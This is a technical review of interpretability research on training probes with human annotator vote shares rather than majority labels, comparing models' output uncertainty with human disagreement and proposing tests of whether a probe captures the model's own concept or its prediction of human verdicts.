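A network can learn from a label distribution one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image network from scratch on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10H and tested it on the other 2,000. In one version, they randomly drew one vote per image before each pass through the data and used it as an ordinary hard label. On average, this gives the same gradient as training on the full distribution.

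| Training labels | Cross-entropy with the votes | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Label distributions | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One random vote per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |
| One random vote per pass, distributions shuffled between images | 2.297 | 12.0% | −0.01 |

Training on one random vote per example worked as well as training on the full distribution, as long as the votes were redrawn during training. Keeping the same votes for 50 passes raised the cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.669. A network trained on the same single vote for that long can fit it as if it were the correct answer.

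Shuffling the distributions reduced the network to guessing. Its cross-entropy was almost exactly ln 10 (2.303), the score for giving all ten classes the same probability. However, this control also separates each image from its majority label, so it can't show how much the minority votes contribute. Shuffling distributions only among images with the same majority label would test that, because each image would keep its majority label but receive another image's level of disagreement.

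Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then gave the network only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. Training on single votes did better than training on distributions computed from the same number of votes in all 12 comparisons (four vote counts and three ways of choosing the single vote). With ten votes, the cross-entropy was 0.579 for distributions and between 0.537 and 0.549 for single votes. The evidence is weak, because there were only five runs per setting and no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Training on distributions even scored worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), so the variation between experiments was about as large as the gains.

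If the advantage is real, a linear probe should show much less of it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the randomness of single votes affects which one training reaches. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that networks trained on random votes ended in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. The largest curvature was 105 for these networks and 242 for networks trained on distributions.

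The loss of a linear probe is convex, and with a penalty on w it has exactly one minimum. Both methods reach it if the training steps become small enough by the end. Without a penalty, many weight vectors can fit the vote shares exactly when there are more dimensions than comments. But gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training activations to w, and if no share is 0 or 1, normally just one combination of them fits exactly. The two methods therefore still lead to the same probe. Any remaining difference would come from stopping early or using large steps. With few votes per comment, a penalty or pseudo-counts can reduce overfitting more predictably.

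### Results across many methods and datasets

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, which covered topics including hate speech, misogyny, moral sentiment and legal problems. They fine-tuned small language models on all six and Llama 3 8B on the five in English. Two of the simplest methods did best. One treats every vote as a separate training example, and the other trains on the label distribution as the target. Each beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

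For label distributions, eight of the ten exceptions were on measures that use only the top answer, and eight involved Llama. For separate votes, five of the ten exceptions were on the Arabic misogyny dataset, which had only about 1,000 examples with three votes each. The other five involved Llama. More elaborate methods rarely helped. Even when Kurniawan and colleagues trained a network directly on the evaluation measure, one of the two simple methods usually did at least as well.

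With Llama, training on separate votes also worked better on two datasets than training on label distributions, and training longer on the distributions didn't eliminate the difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large network benefits from fitting one vote at a time. A linear probe wouldn't, because when every comment has the same number of votes, the two methods have the same loss and the same minimum.

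An older comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. Uma and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets and scored them against reference labels (mostly from experts) and against the annotators' votes. The table shows the results for three of the datasets.

| Task | Training labels | Accuracy against reference labels | Cross-entropy with the votes | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
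|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | Reference | 89.1% | 3.35 | 0.413 |
| | Majority | 78.1% | 2.58 | 0.353 |
| | Distribution | 79.8% | 1.36 | 0.207 |
| Relations in medical texts | Reference | 84.9% | 0.57 | 0.251 |
| | Majority | 75.2% | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| | Distribution | 75.6% | 0.31 | 0.148 |
| Objects in CIFAR-10H images | Reference | 65.6% | 2.61 | 0.405 |
| | Majority | 65.3% | 2.63 | 0.399 |
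| | Distribution | 66.5% | 1.11 | 0.427 |

The ranking of the methods reverses on the two language tasks, where training on reference labels gave the highest accuracy but the worst match with the votes. This is expected when annotators and experts apply different standards, because a classifier learns the standard of whoever labelled its training data. The figures for tweets exaggerate the benefit of training on distributions, because Uma and colleagues applied a softmax to the votes and used the result both to train and to score the classifier.

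On the images, training on distributions more than halved the cross-entropy but slightly increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is probably because most CIFAR-10H images have nearly unanimous votes, which a very confident classifier matches almost perfectly whenever it is right. Its confident mistakes greatly raise the cross-entropy, but each can add only a limited amount to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

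Uma and colleagues also found that discarding contested items before training, a common practice, usually made classifiers worse. Accuracy with majority labels fell from 78.1% to 72.2% on parts of speech, and from 90.7% to 68.5% on a task about whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned. The exception was a set of outdoor scenes, where accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.1%.

Majority voting can also be less accurate than other methods that assume a single correct answer. On the task about phrases, annotators were right 78% of the time on average. A statistical model that estimated each annotator's reliability recovered the correct label for 98% of the items, compared with 89% for majority voting. Classifiers trained on the model's labels were 92.9% accurate.

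The same kind of model is unsuitable when disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. Kohli applied one to the smaller part of DICES. It treated people who called a conversation safe as unreliable annotators, and it assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single answer for 98% of the conversations. With ten votes per conversation, its labels had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full panel's votes, compared with 0.32 for the raw vote shares.

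### New data and uncertain concept labels

A probe often has to work on texts or judges that differ from those in its training data. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, tested how well models trained on crowd labels handle new data in four language tasks. On textual entailment and medical relations, soft labels from crowdworkers gave better results on new data than expert labels, but both training sets had fewer than 1,000 examples and the results varied widely. Uma and colleagues had found the opposite for medical relations within one dataset.

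For toxicity, the training labels came from annotators chosen because they identified as African American or LGBTQ, and the test labels came from the original crowd. Training on majority labels gave an F1 score almost 20 points lower than training on the original crowd's labels. Soft labels did much better than majority labels, but plain vote shares did significantly worse than soft labels from models of annotator reliability. On entailment and medical relations, soft labels from those models did worse than a softmax of the votes. Wright and Augenstein got the most consistent results by combining several kinds of soft label into one distribution. F1 against a single label doesn't show whether any of these methods predicted the original crowd's vote shares.

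Some earlier work applied soft labels to concepts directly. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied concept bottleneck models and a variant of them. These networks first predict concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then use those predictions to give a final answer, such as the species. If a user corrects a concept, the network recalculates its answer. Networks trained on definite labels performed poorly when unsure users entered a probability instead of yes or no.

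Training on uncertain labels had mixed results. On artificial images of digits, moderate uncertainty in the training labels made the networks more robust to uncertain corrections, but too much was harmful. Training on uncertain labels also helped with bird photographs, for which annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". With chest X-rays, the way the training data represented the label "uncertain" made little difference, partly because only 5% of annotations had that label. All these results measure the final answer after a user's corrections, so they don't show whether the concept predictions came closer to human judgements.

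### The comparison nobody has published

Literature searches found no study that trains probes on a language model's middle layers with both annotator distributions and majority votes, then compares the probes' directions and their effects on the model's behaviour. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* has a suitable setup, with linear probes on the last token's activations in six open models, but its labels are only 0 or 1.

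A study could first fit one probe to majority labels and another to vote shares, using the same activations, and then refit only the scale and offset of the majority-label probe to vote shares on separate comments. If the two probes then predicted votes on new comments equally well, training on distributions would have improved only the scale and offset. A monitor that flags the highest-scoring comments would gain nothing from that improvement. If the vote-share probe still predicted better, its direction would contain information about the votes that the majority-label probe's direction lacked.

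Two majority-label probes fitted to different halves of the comments would provide a baseline for the angle between the two directions.

The last step would be to shift the model's activations by the same distance along each direction and measure how its own verdicts change. The direction that predicts votes better could have the smaller effect. That would happen if the extra information about the votes came from the model's prediction of human verdicts and the model didn't use that prediction to reach its own verdicts.

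## How closely models' own uncertainty follows human disagreement

Human vote shares would be a good substitute for a model's own verdicts if the model's uncertainty matched human disagreement on each comment. Several studies have compared models' outputs with human votes without using probes. Most find that a model's answers are more one-sided than the votes, even when the model can estimate fairly well how people would split.

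### Three measures of a model's uncertainty

Suppose an analyst asks the forum-moderating model whether comment C is rude and allows only "yes" or "no". Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to 1, are one measure of its uncertainty. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that researchers can read these probabilities directly but can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials.

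The analyst can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it to estimate how people would vote. This table continues the earlier example with invented results.

| Measure | Question | Result for C | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Is this comment rude? | 0.95 for "yes" | The model's own verdict |
| Repeated samples | The same question, 100 times | About 95 "yes" | The model's own verdict |
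| Stated estimate | How many of 100 people would call it rude? | 50 | The model's prediction of human verdicts |

Token probabilities and repeated samples agree, apart from sampling error, if the model answers immediately at a temperature of 1. Temperature is the number that the model's scores are divided by before each draw, so at 0.7, an answer with a probability of 0.95 is drawn with a probability of 0.985. The two measures can also differ when the model reasons before answering, because each sample follows a different line of reasoning, while the token probabilities after one line of reasoning apply only to that line.

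A stated estimate reflects the model's prediction of human verdicts, not its own verdict. The other two measures reflect the model's own verdict only if the prompt asks for it. If the prompt asks what most people would say, they reflect the same kind of prediction.

Even with the right prompt, neither measure has to match how strongly the concept is present inside the model. Suppose the model's internal rudeness score is 0.1 above its dividing line for one comment and 1 above it for another, and the later layers multiply this score by 30 to get the log odds of "yes". The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.95 and almost exactly 1, so both comments look clear-cut, although the first is close to the dividing line. Rewording the question or reordering the options can also shift the probabilities, even though the comment is the same.

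A model's repeated answers can differ widely from a distribution it describes correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A all 200 times, but gave the correct shares when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, the total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for descriptions and between 0.43 and 0.52 for repeated samples. On some targets, the two highest scores differed by more than 14. Producing a 70–30 split from that gap would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

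*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro, a larger model, also failed to sample correctly from simple distributions. Choosing at random on request is a different task from judging a comment, but these results show that a model can have a graded quantity available without reflecting it in its answers.

### Emotions and moral dilemmas

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40 answers per text from each of four language models, using 2,000 GoEmotions texts with three to five annotators each. For comparison, it included a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions labels. The entropy correlations in the table are rank correlations.

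| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

Having so few annotators makes the human entropies noisy, which lowers every correlation, but RoBERTa's was still about twice as high as the others. The weaker correlations may not come from variation between answers, since each answer could name several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was about the same at temperature 0 (0.216), where answers hardly vary, as at temperature 1 (0.209), so its entropy probably depends mainly on how many emotions each answer named.

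For a probe, the order of the texts matters more than these distances, because training adjusts the probe's scale and offset. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues also report the rank correlation across texts between the share of a model's answers that named it and the share of annotators who named it. This correlation was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express in explicit words, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which depends more on context. Vote shares could therefore be a reasonable guide to these models' own concept of gratitude and a poor guide to their concept of approval, although noisy labels may explain part of the difference.

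Models are similarly one-sided in their moral judgements. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with about 32 human verdicts on each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The average difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 0.25 for the GPT models, which came closest, and 0.28 for the Claude models. Combining answers from all the models lowered the difference to 0.22.

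The match was good when people agreed and got worse as they disagreed more. Near an even split, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

We should expect this pattern from any judge with firm opinions. If people split 55–45, a judge who always gives the majority verdict is off by 0.45, but if they split 95–5, that judge is off by only 0.05. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly across levels of agreement, so such a judge would have an average difference of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The result shows that the models' answers vary too little, but it doesn't show that their internal scores rank the dilemmas differently than people do.

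Some of the difference may also come from wording. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas to prevent the models from recognising them, so the models and the people judged different versions.

### Disagreement on the same texts

Models tend to differ from people, and from one another, on texts that people disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, classified them themselves, and had 13 language models apply the same written definitions. On the seven tasks with the more reliable human labels, the models agreed with one of the three researchers 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% when they disagreed.

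With three people and two possible answers, if two people disagree, the third person's answer determines the majority. The 66% is therefore how often the models sided with the majority in a two-to-one split, which is almost exactly the rate we would expect from copying one of the three people at random.

Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". The average was 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. A value of 0.250 corresponds to roughly 11 models against 2, while a two-to-one human split has a value of 0.444. The models were therefore less divided than the researchers on the split texts. Selecting texts on which three people split exaggerates this gap, because such texts are usually less divisive than a two-to-one vote suggests.

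For most models, small changes in the prompt altered more answers on texts that divided the researchers than on other texts. This suggests that many contested texts are close to the individual model's own dividing line. Rewording the prompt gives better evidence of a single model's uncertainty than comparing models does, because thirteen models could each be confident about a text and still disagree if their dividing lines differed.

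Other results are consistent with this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studied the probabilities that models assign to words such as "unlikely". The models' answers varied most, and differed most between models, for "possible", a word whose meaning people also disagree about. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 language-inference items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation.

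Some of this shared disagreement comes from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definition for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models' agreement with the researchers reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

### Predicting how people would split

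Models predict the spread of human answers better when asked for it directly than when they simulate people one at a time. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 US opinion-poll questions. When it answered as 100 different people, each with a described background, the distribution of its answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real poll. Asking it once for the whole distribution reduced the distance to 0.22. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

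*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared models' token probabilities with their stated estimates on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.766. For three open models, the average was only 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for stated estimates. When the models were not instructed to answer as a member of any group, the two measures had the same most probable answer for only 56% to 68% of the questions.

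The stated estimates were too flat, which can make them look more accurate than they are. OLMo-3.1-32B's estimates matched the answers from Mongolia more closely than those from almost any other country, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the nearly even spread of Mongolian answers, which a flat estimate matches whatever the model has learned about the country.

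In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested stated estimates on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. To measure how well each method identified the texts that divided annotators, they correlated the predicted variance, p(1 − p), with the human variance. Stated estimates did better than ten repeated samples in 95% of 120 comparisons, but repeated samples were usually better at predicting the majority label.

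This comparison provides little evidence about the models' own verdicts, because the prompt for the repeated samples asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would give the majority label all ten times, even for a text on which people split 60–40.

### What reasoning changes

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with conventional chatbots, which they ran both with and without written step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, although the smaller models in the R1 series learned by imitating R1's reasoning. The models tested had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

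The table covers only texts where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. It gives the average gap between the stated estimate and the true vote share when the prompt contained no examples.

| Judgement | Chatbot, direct answer | Chatbot, chain-of-thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
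| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did better than the chatbots in only 18% of 50 comparisons on these contested texts. In the table, their disadvantage is clearest against chatbots using ordinary chain-of-thought. Compared with chatbots answering directly, the reasoning models were closer to the votes on four of the five judgements when the prompt had no examples, but further from them on four of the five when it did.

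All these gaps are large for contested texts. Every vote share in this set lies between one-third and two-thirds, so an estimate of 0.5 for every text would be off by at most 0.167. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's response was based on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional model's response took account of people's different backgrounds. Forcing the reasoning models to reason at greater length rarely helped.

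When models gave their own verdicts, however, reasoning brought their probabilities slightly closer to the human votes. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities of seven reasoning models with the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, before and after the models reasoned. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell on all three parts of the dataset, from 0.085 to 0.078, from 0.134 to 0.121 and from 0.102 to 0.087. The paper did not use the usual softmax to convert scores to probabilities for these figures, but a check with softmax gave the same overall pattern.

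Chen and colleagues then inserted one model's reasoning into another and measured how much of the variation in the results came from the reasoning text and how much from the model reading it. On one part of ChaosNLI, the text explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in divergence, while the model reading it explained 83%. On the other two parts, the model explained 68% and 77% of the variation in divergence. The reasoning therefore largely determines which answer ranks first, but the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model.

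The near-total effect on accuracy is unsurprising, because the reasoning usually ends by stating an answer. With the last tenth of the text removed, the reasoning explained only 65% of the variation in accuracy on the first part of the dataset. The timing of a probe therefore matters. If a moderating model reasons before it deletes a comment, activations from the end of the comment precede the model's verdict.

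### Consequences for a probe's target

Models can often estimate how people would split even when their own answers are much more one-sided, so the moderating model in the earlier example is realistic. A probe trained on vote shares may well find such a model's prediction of human verdicts instead of the model's own concept.

An analyst who wants to probe the model's own concept should therefore also collect the model's own judgements. One way is to ask for them in several wordings, reversing the order of the options half the time, and average the log odds of "yes". Log odds are more useful than probabilities because they still distinguish between comments whose probabilities are all close to 1. The analyst can then compare the ranking of comments by average log odds with their ranking by vote share. If the two rankings match closely, vote shares are a reasonable target even when the model's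 answers are much more one-sided than the votes.

The stated estimate comes from separately asking the model how 100 people would vote. Comparing this estimate with the model's own verdict identifies the comments on which the two differ. Liu and colleagues propose blending token probabilities with stated estimates, which made the most probable answer match the model's own in 95.6% of cases instead of 71.6%, with only a small loss of accuracy about human opinion. The blend is useful for simulating surveys but would be a poor target for a probe because it combines the two quantities the analyst is trying to separate.

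### Whether post-training hides graded information

Post-training might instead explain the one-sided answers. In this stage, developers take a base model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This could make the output more one-sided while the internal layers keep a graded concept close to the human one. Vote shares would then be a better target for probes than the model's answers suggest.

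There is good evidence that post-training changes models' outputs. Jang and colleagues compared three model families and found that models in all three were worse at sampling from a given distribution after post-training. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage, the average distance from the target distribution rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive post-training stages. Training another base model further on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) likewise found that instruction-tuned models matched target distributions less well than base models on every task it tested.

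Post-training has a less uniform effect on how well models match human opinions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), it lowered OLMo-2's match with human answers on two surveys but raised it on a third. On the first two, correcting the outputs with human data helped the post-trained models much more than the base model, which supports the idea that some of the lost information can be recovered.

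But sharper outputs can't be the whole explanation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on nearly 26 million responses from psychology experiments. Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. If post-training only made a model more certain, its most probable answer would stay the same and match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that this rate changed, so post-training must also have changed some of the models' most probable answers.

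Base models don't match people perfectly either. Madaan and colleagues found that the token probabilities of base Llama and Mistral models got closer to the ChaosNLI votes with model size, but remained much further from them than one group of people's votes were from another's.

The most direct evidence about the internal layers comes from Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 30 open models, consisting of 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On 421 general-knowledge questions with four options, the models' output uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with the entropy of people's answers, and instruction tuning usually weakened this correlation. Moore and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the human entropy from the models' activations. For Gemma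 2 9B, the best probe reached a correlation of about 0.6 on held-out questions, compared with 0.32 for the best measure of output uncertainty.

The comparison favours the probes, because they were fitted to human data and the output measures were not. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also raises the figure a little. People may disagree on a question simply because it is hard, so the probes may have detected difficulty or obscurity. The outputs matched human entropy only very weakly on a dataset of opinion questions, which are closer to judgements of rudeness. Moore and colleagues did not train probes on that dataset.

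Their result does show that a model's activations can contain more information about human disagreement than its answers do. This could be because the model has a graded concept that post-training hides, or because it separately predicts how people respond. Measuring outputs can't distinguish these explanations, so an analyst has to change the activations and see whether the model's own verdicts change.

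## Testing whose concept the probe has found

Comparing a model's answers with people's can show that they judge comments differently, but not whose judgment a probe has detected. The clearest evidence that probes can distinguish the two comes from studies of mathematics problems, where researchers can measure difficulty for people and for a particular model separately.

### Difficulty for people and for the model

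In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The students' results give each problem a human difficulty score. The researchers also recorded how often language models solved each problem, making 50 attempts per problem with two small Qwen models and five with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. They then trained linear probes to predict both measures from the model's activations before it began its answer.

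The table gives rank correlations on test problems. The "words only" columns show how well a regression on word frequencies predicted the same measure.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words only | Own success, probe | Own success, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
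| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Every model's activations predicted what students find hard better than they predicted the model's own success. Noise in the success rates explains some of this gap. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, five attempts per problem would limit even a perfect probe to a correlation of about 0.85. With 50 attempts, as for the Qwen models, the limit would be about 0.98, so noise can't explain their gap. Wording explains more of it, because word frequencies alone predict human difficulty well. Activations improve on that correlation by 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success, although improvements are harder to achieve when the correlation is already high.

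Human difficulty and model difficulty may also have become less correlated as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between the own-success probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort, but the probe's correlation with actual success fell by the same proportion, about 30%. A noisier probe would produce both declines, even if the relationship between the two kinds of difficulty hadn't changed.

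A comparison of predictions is more convincing. At every level of effort, the own-success probe was better at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail than human difficulty scores based on students' results. The activations therefore contain information about the model's failures that those scores lack.

Human difficulty may still matter for other outputs. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the length of its reasoning follows human difficulty more closely than the model's own chance of failing, though such problems may simply need more steps.

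An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), found a similar gap across 60 models. The best probe for human difficulty reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for difficulty scores based on language models' results. This comparison is less direct because the human scores covered competition problems, while the model-based scores covered school word problems and came from other models on a public leaderboard rather than the model being probed.

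Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model through reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 64.7% to 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for model-based difficulty got worse by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. The model-based labels described how other models had performed, and training had changed this one. An analyst who wants labels from the model itself should therefore collect them again for every new version.

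These results show that a human quantity, such as difficulty for students, can be easy to read from a model's activations even when another quantity better predicts what the model does. This hasn't been shown for concepts like rudeness. Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model are different by definition, and the model's success is an outcome rather than a judgement it makes. When a model labels a comment rude, it uses the same word as the annotators, so its concept could be much closer to theirs.

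### A test in four steps

For a category such as rudeness, an analyst can test directly whether a probe has found the model's own concept or its prediction of human verdicts:

1. Fit one probe to human vote shares and another to the model's own verdicts, using the same activations.
2. Compare the two probes' directions, and their predictions for new comments on which people and the model differ.
3. Push the activations along each direction and record whether the model's verdict changes, or only its estimate of what people would say.
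4. Repeat the comparison and the push with a probe trained on majority labels.

None of the studies described here carries out all four steps on a contested category, but several have tried individual steps on other concepts.

### Collecting the model's own verdicts

Labels based on the model's own answers reflect everything that affects those answers, including chance and the wording of the question. Averaging the log odds of "yes" over several wordings reduces this noise.

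A more serious problem is that the probe may learn which word the model is about to output. The probe's direction would then mean "the answer is yes", and steering the model along it would change the answer to any yes-or-no question. To guard against this, researchers can ask whether the comment is rude in half the prompts and whether it is acceptable in the other half, so that "yes" doesn't always mean "rude".

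In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a proposed answer was correct. They fitted a probe to the true labels, using activations from just before the model's reply, and it reached an AUROC of 0.815. The same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect* for the same items.

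To correct for this, they gave a model the same item with different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. The differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of E are these directions, the corrected probe has weights

w′ = w − EEᵀw

The correction removes the part of w that responds to how the model has to express its answer. The corrected probe had an AUROC of 0.802 on the negated question. On a set of chatbot responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, the correction raised the AUROC for the negated question from 0.480 to 0.891.

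They then fitted a probe to the models' own yes-or-no verdicts and applied the same correction. The corrected probe used activations from the negated question to predict the verdict on the plain question, with a median AUROC of 0.924. The figure was 0.953 on items where the two answers implied opposite judgements, but on those items the model gave the same word both times, so a probe that only detected the upcoming word would also have predicted the plain verdict. The overall figure is better evidence of a stable judgement because it includes items on which the word changed.

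Choosing the right layer and penalty also helps. Halfway through the network, the uncorrected probe worked almost equally well for both questions (0.786 and 0.783), and the gap appeared only in later layers. Logistic probes with a weak penalty transferred much less well between answer formats than those with a strong one. An analyst should therefore try middle layers first and choose the penalty by testing the probe on a wording it hasn't seen.

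A yes-or-no question also requires a verdict when the model may not have one. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* adds a "neither" class to its probes, trained on statements about invented things such as a city called Norminsk. This lets a probe distinguish statements the model has no basis to judge from statements it finds about equally likely to be true or false. An analyst could add a similar class to a rudeness probe, using comments in a made-up language. Borderline comments would not belong in that class, because the model may have a well-developed graded concept that puts them near the middle.

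### Comparing the probes where people and the model differ

Only comments on which people and the model differ can distinguish the two probes. The analyst should use one set of votes and wordings to find these comments and another to score the probes. Otherwise, the selection will favour comments where an unusual panel or an odd wording created the difference by chance.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used this kind of design for addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 800 sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded the first digit of each answer. They chose the sums so that the model got half of them wrong. One set of probes predicted the model's digit and another predicted the correct digit. In the last layers, both reached more than 90% accuracy.

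The two digits differed in half of the sums, so a single variable could not have produced both results. Comparing the two probes' outputs also predicted with about 90% accuracy whether the model would make a mistake.

A flexible probe might have read the two numbers from the activation and added them itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes recovered the digits of the original numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum worked well only in much later layers, so access to the numbers was not enough. The researchers think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer than that the model holds a clean copy of it.

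For rudeness, the analyst should fit the vote-share probe's scale and offset to the model's verdicts before comparing predictions. Without this adjustment, a model that shares people's concept but applies it more strictly would appear to have a different one. If the adjusted vote-share probe predicts the model's verdicts as well as the own-verdict probe, even on comments where people and the model disagree, there is little reason to think the directions represent different concepts.

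The angle between the directions is harder to interpret. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as harm and betrayal, in small open models. For each kind, it also calculated a direction by subtracting the average activation of neutral texts from that of moral ones. The average cosine between this direction and the probe's was only about 0.7, although both came from the same texts and labels. Directions calculated from a second collection of texts had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 with the originals, partly because that collection had only five texts per concept.

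A cosine of 0.7 between a vote-share probe and an own-verdict probe is not, by itself, evidence that they have found two different concepts. The baseline for comparison is the cosine between two probes of the same kind fitted to separate halves of the comments.

### Pushing the activations

A probe can predict well from a variable that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, the analyst adds a small multiple of a direction to the activations and asks the model, in separate runs, whether the comment is rude and how many of 100 people would call it rude. If the comment comes before the question in the prompt, its activations are identical in both runs, so the analyst can make exactly the same change to them.

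The model may form part of its judgement only after reading the question. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, a probe's AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer and 0.812 after the question. The analyst should therefore also try pushing the activations at the end of the prompt.

Jang and colleagues found that pushing along their probe's direction changed the models' verdicts. When the replies were "yes" and "no", the log odds of the reply meaning "correct" rose by 2.39 per unit of push. When A meant "correct" and B meant "incorrect", they rose by 1.30, and by 0.46 with the letters swapped. If the effects of the judgement and the letter add up, each unit of push shifted the log odds by about 0.88 towards "correct" and 0.42 towards the letter A. Random directions, and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, had almost no effect.

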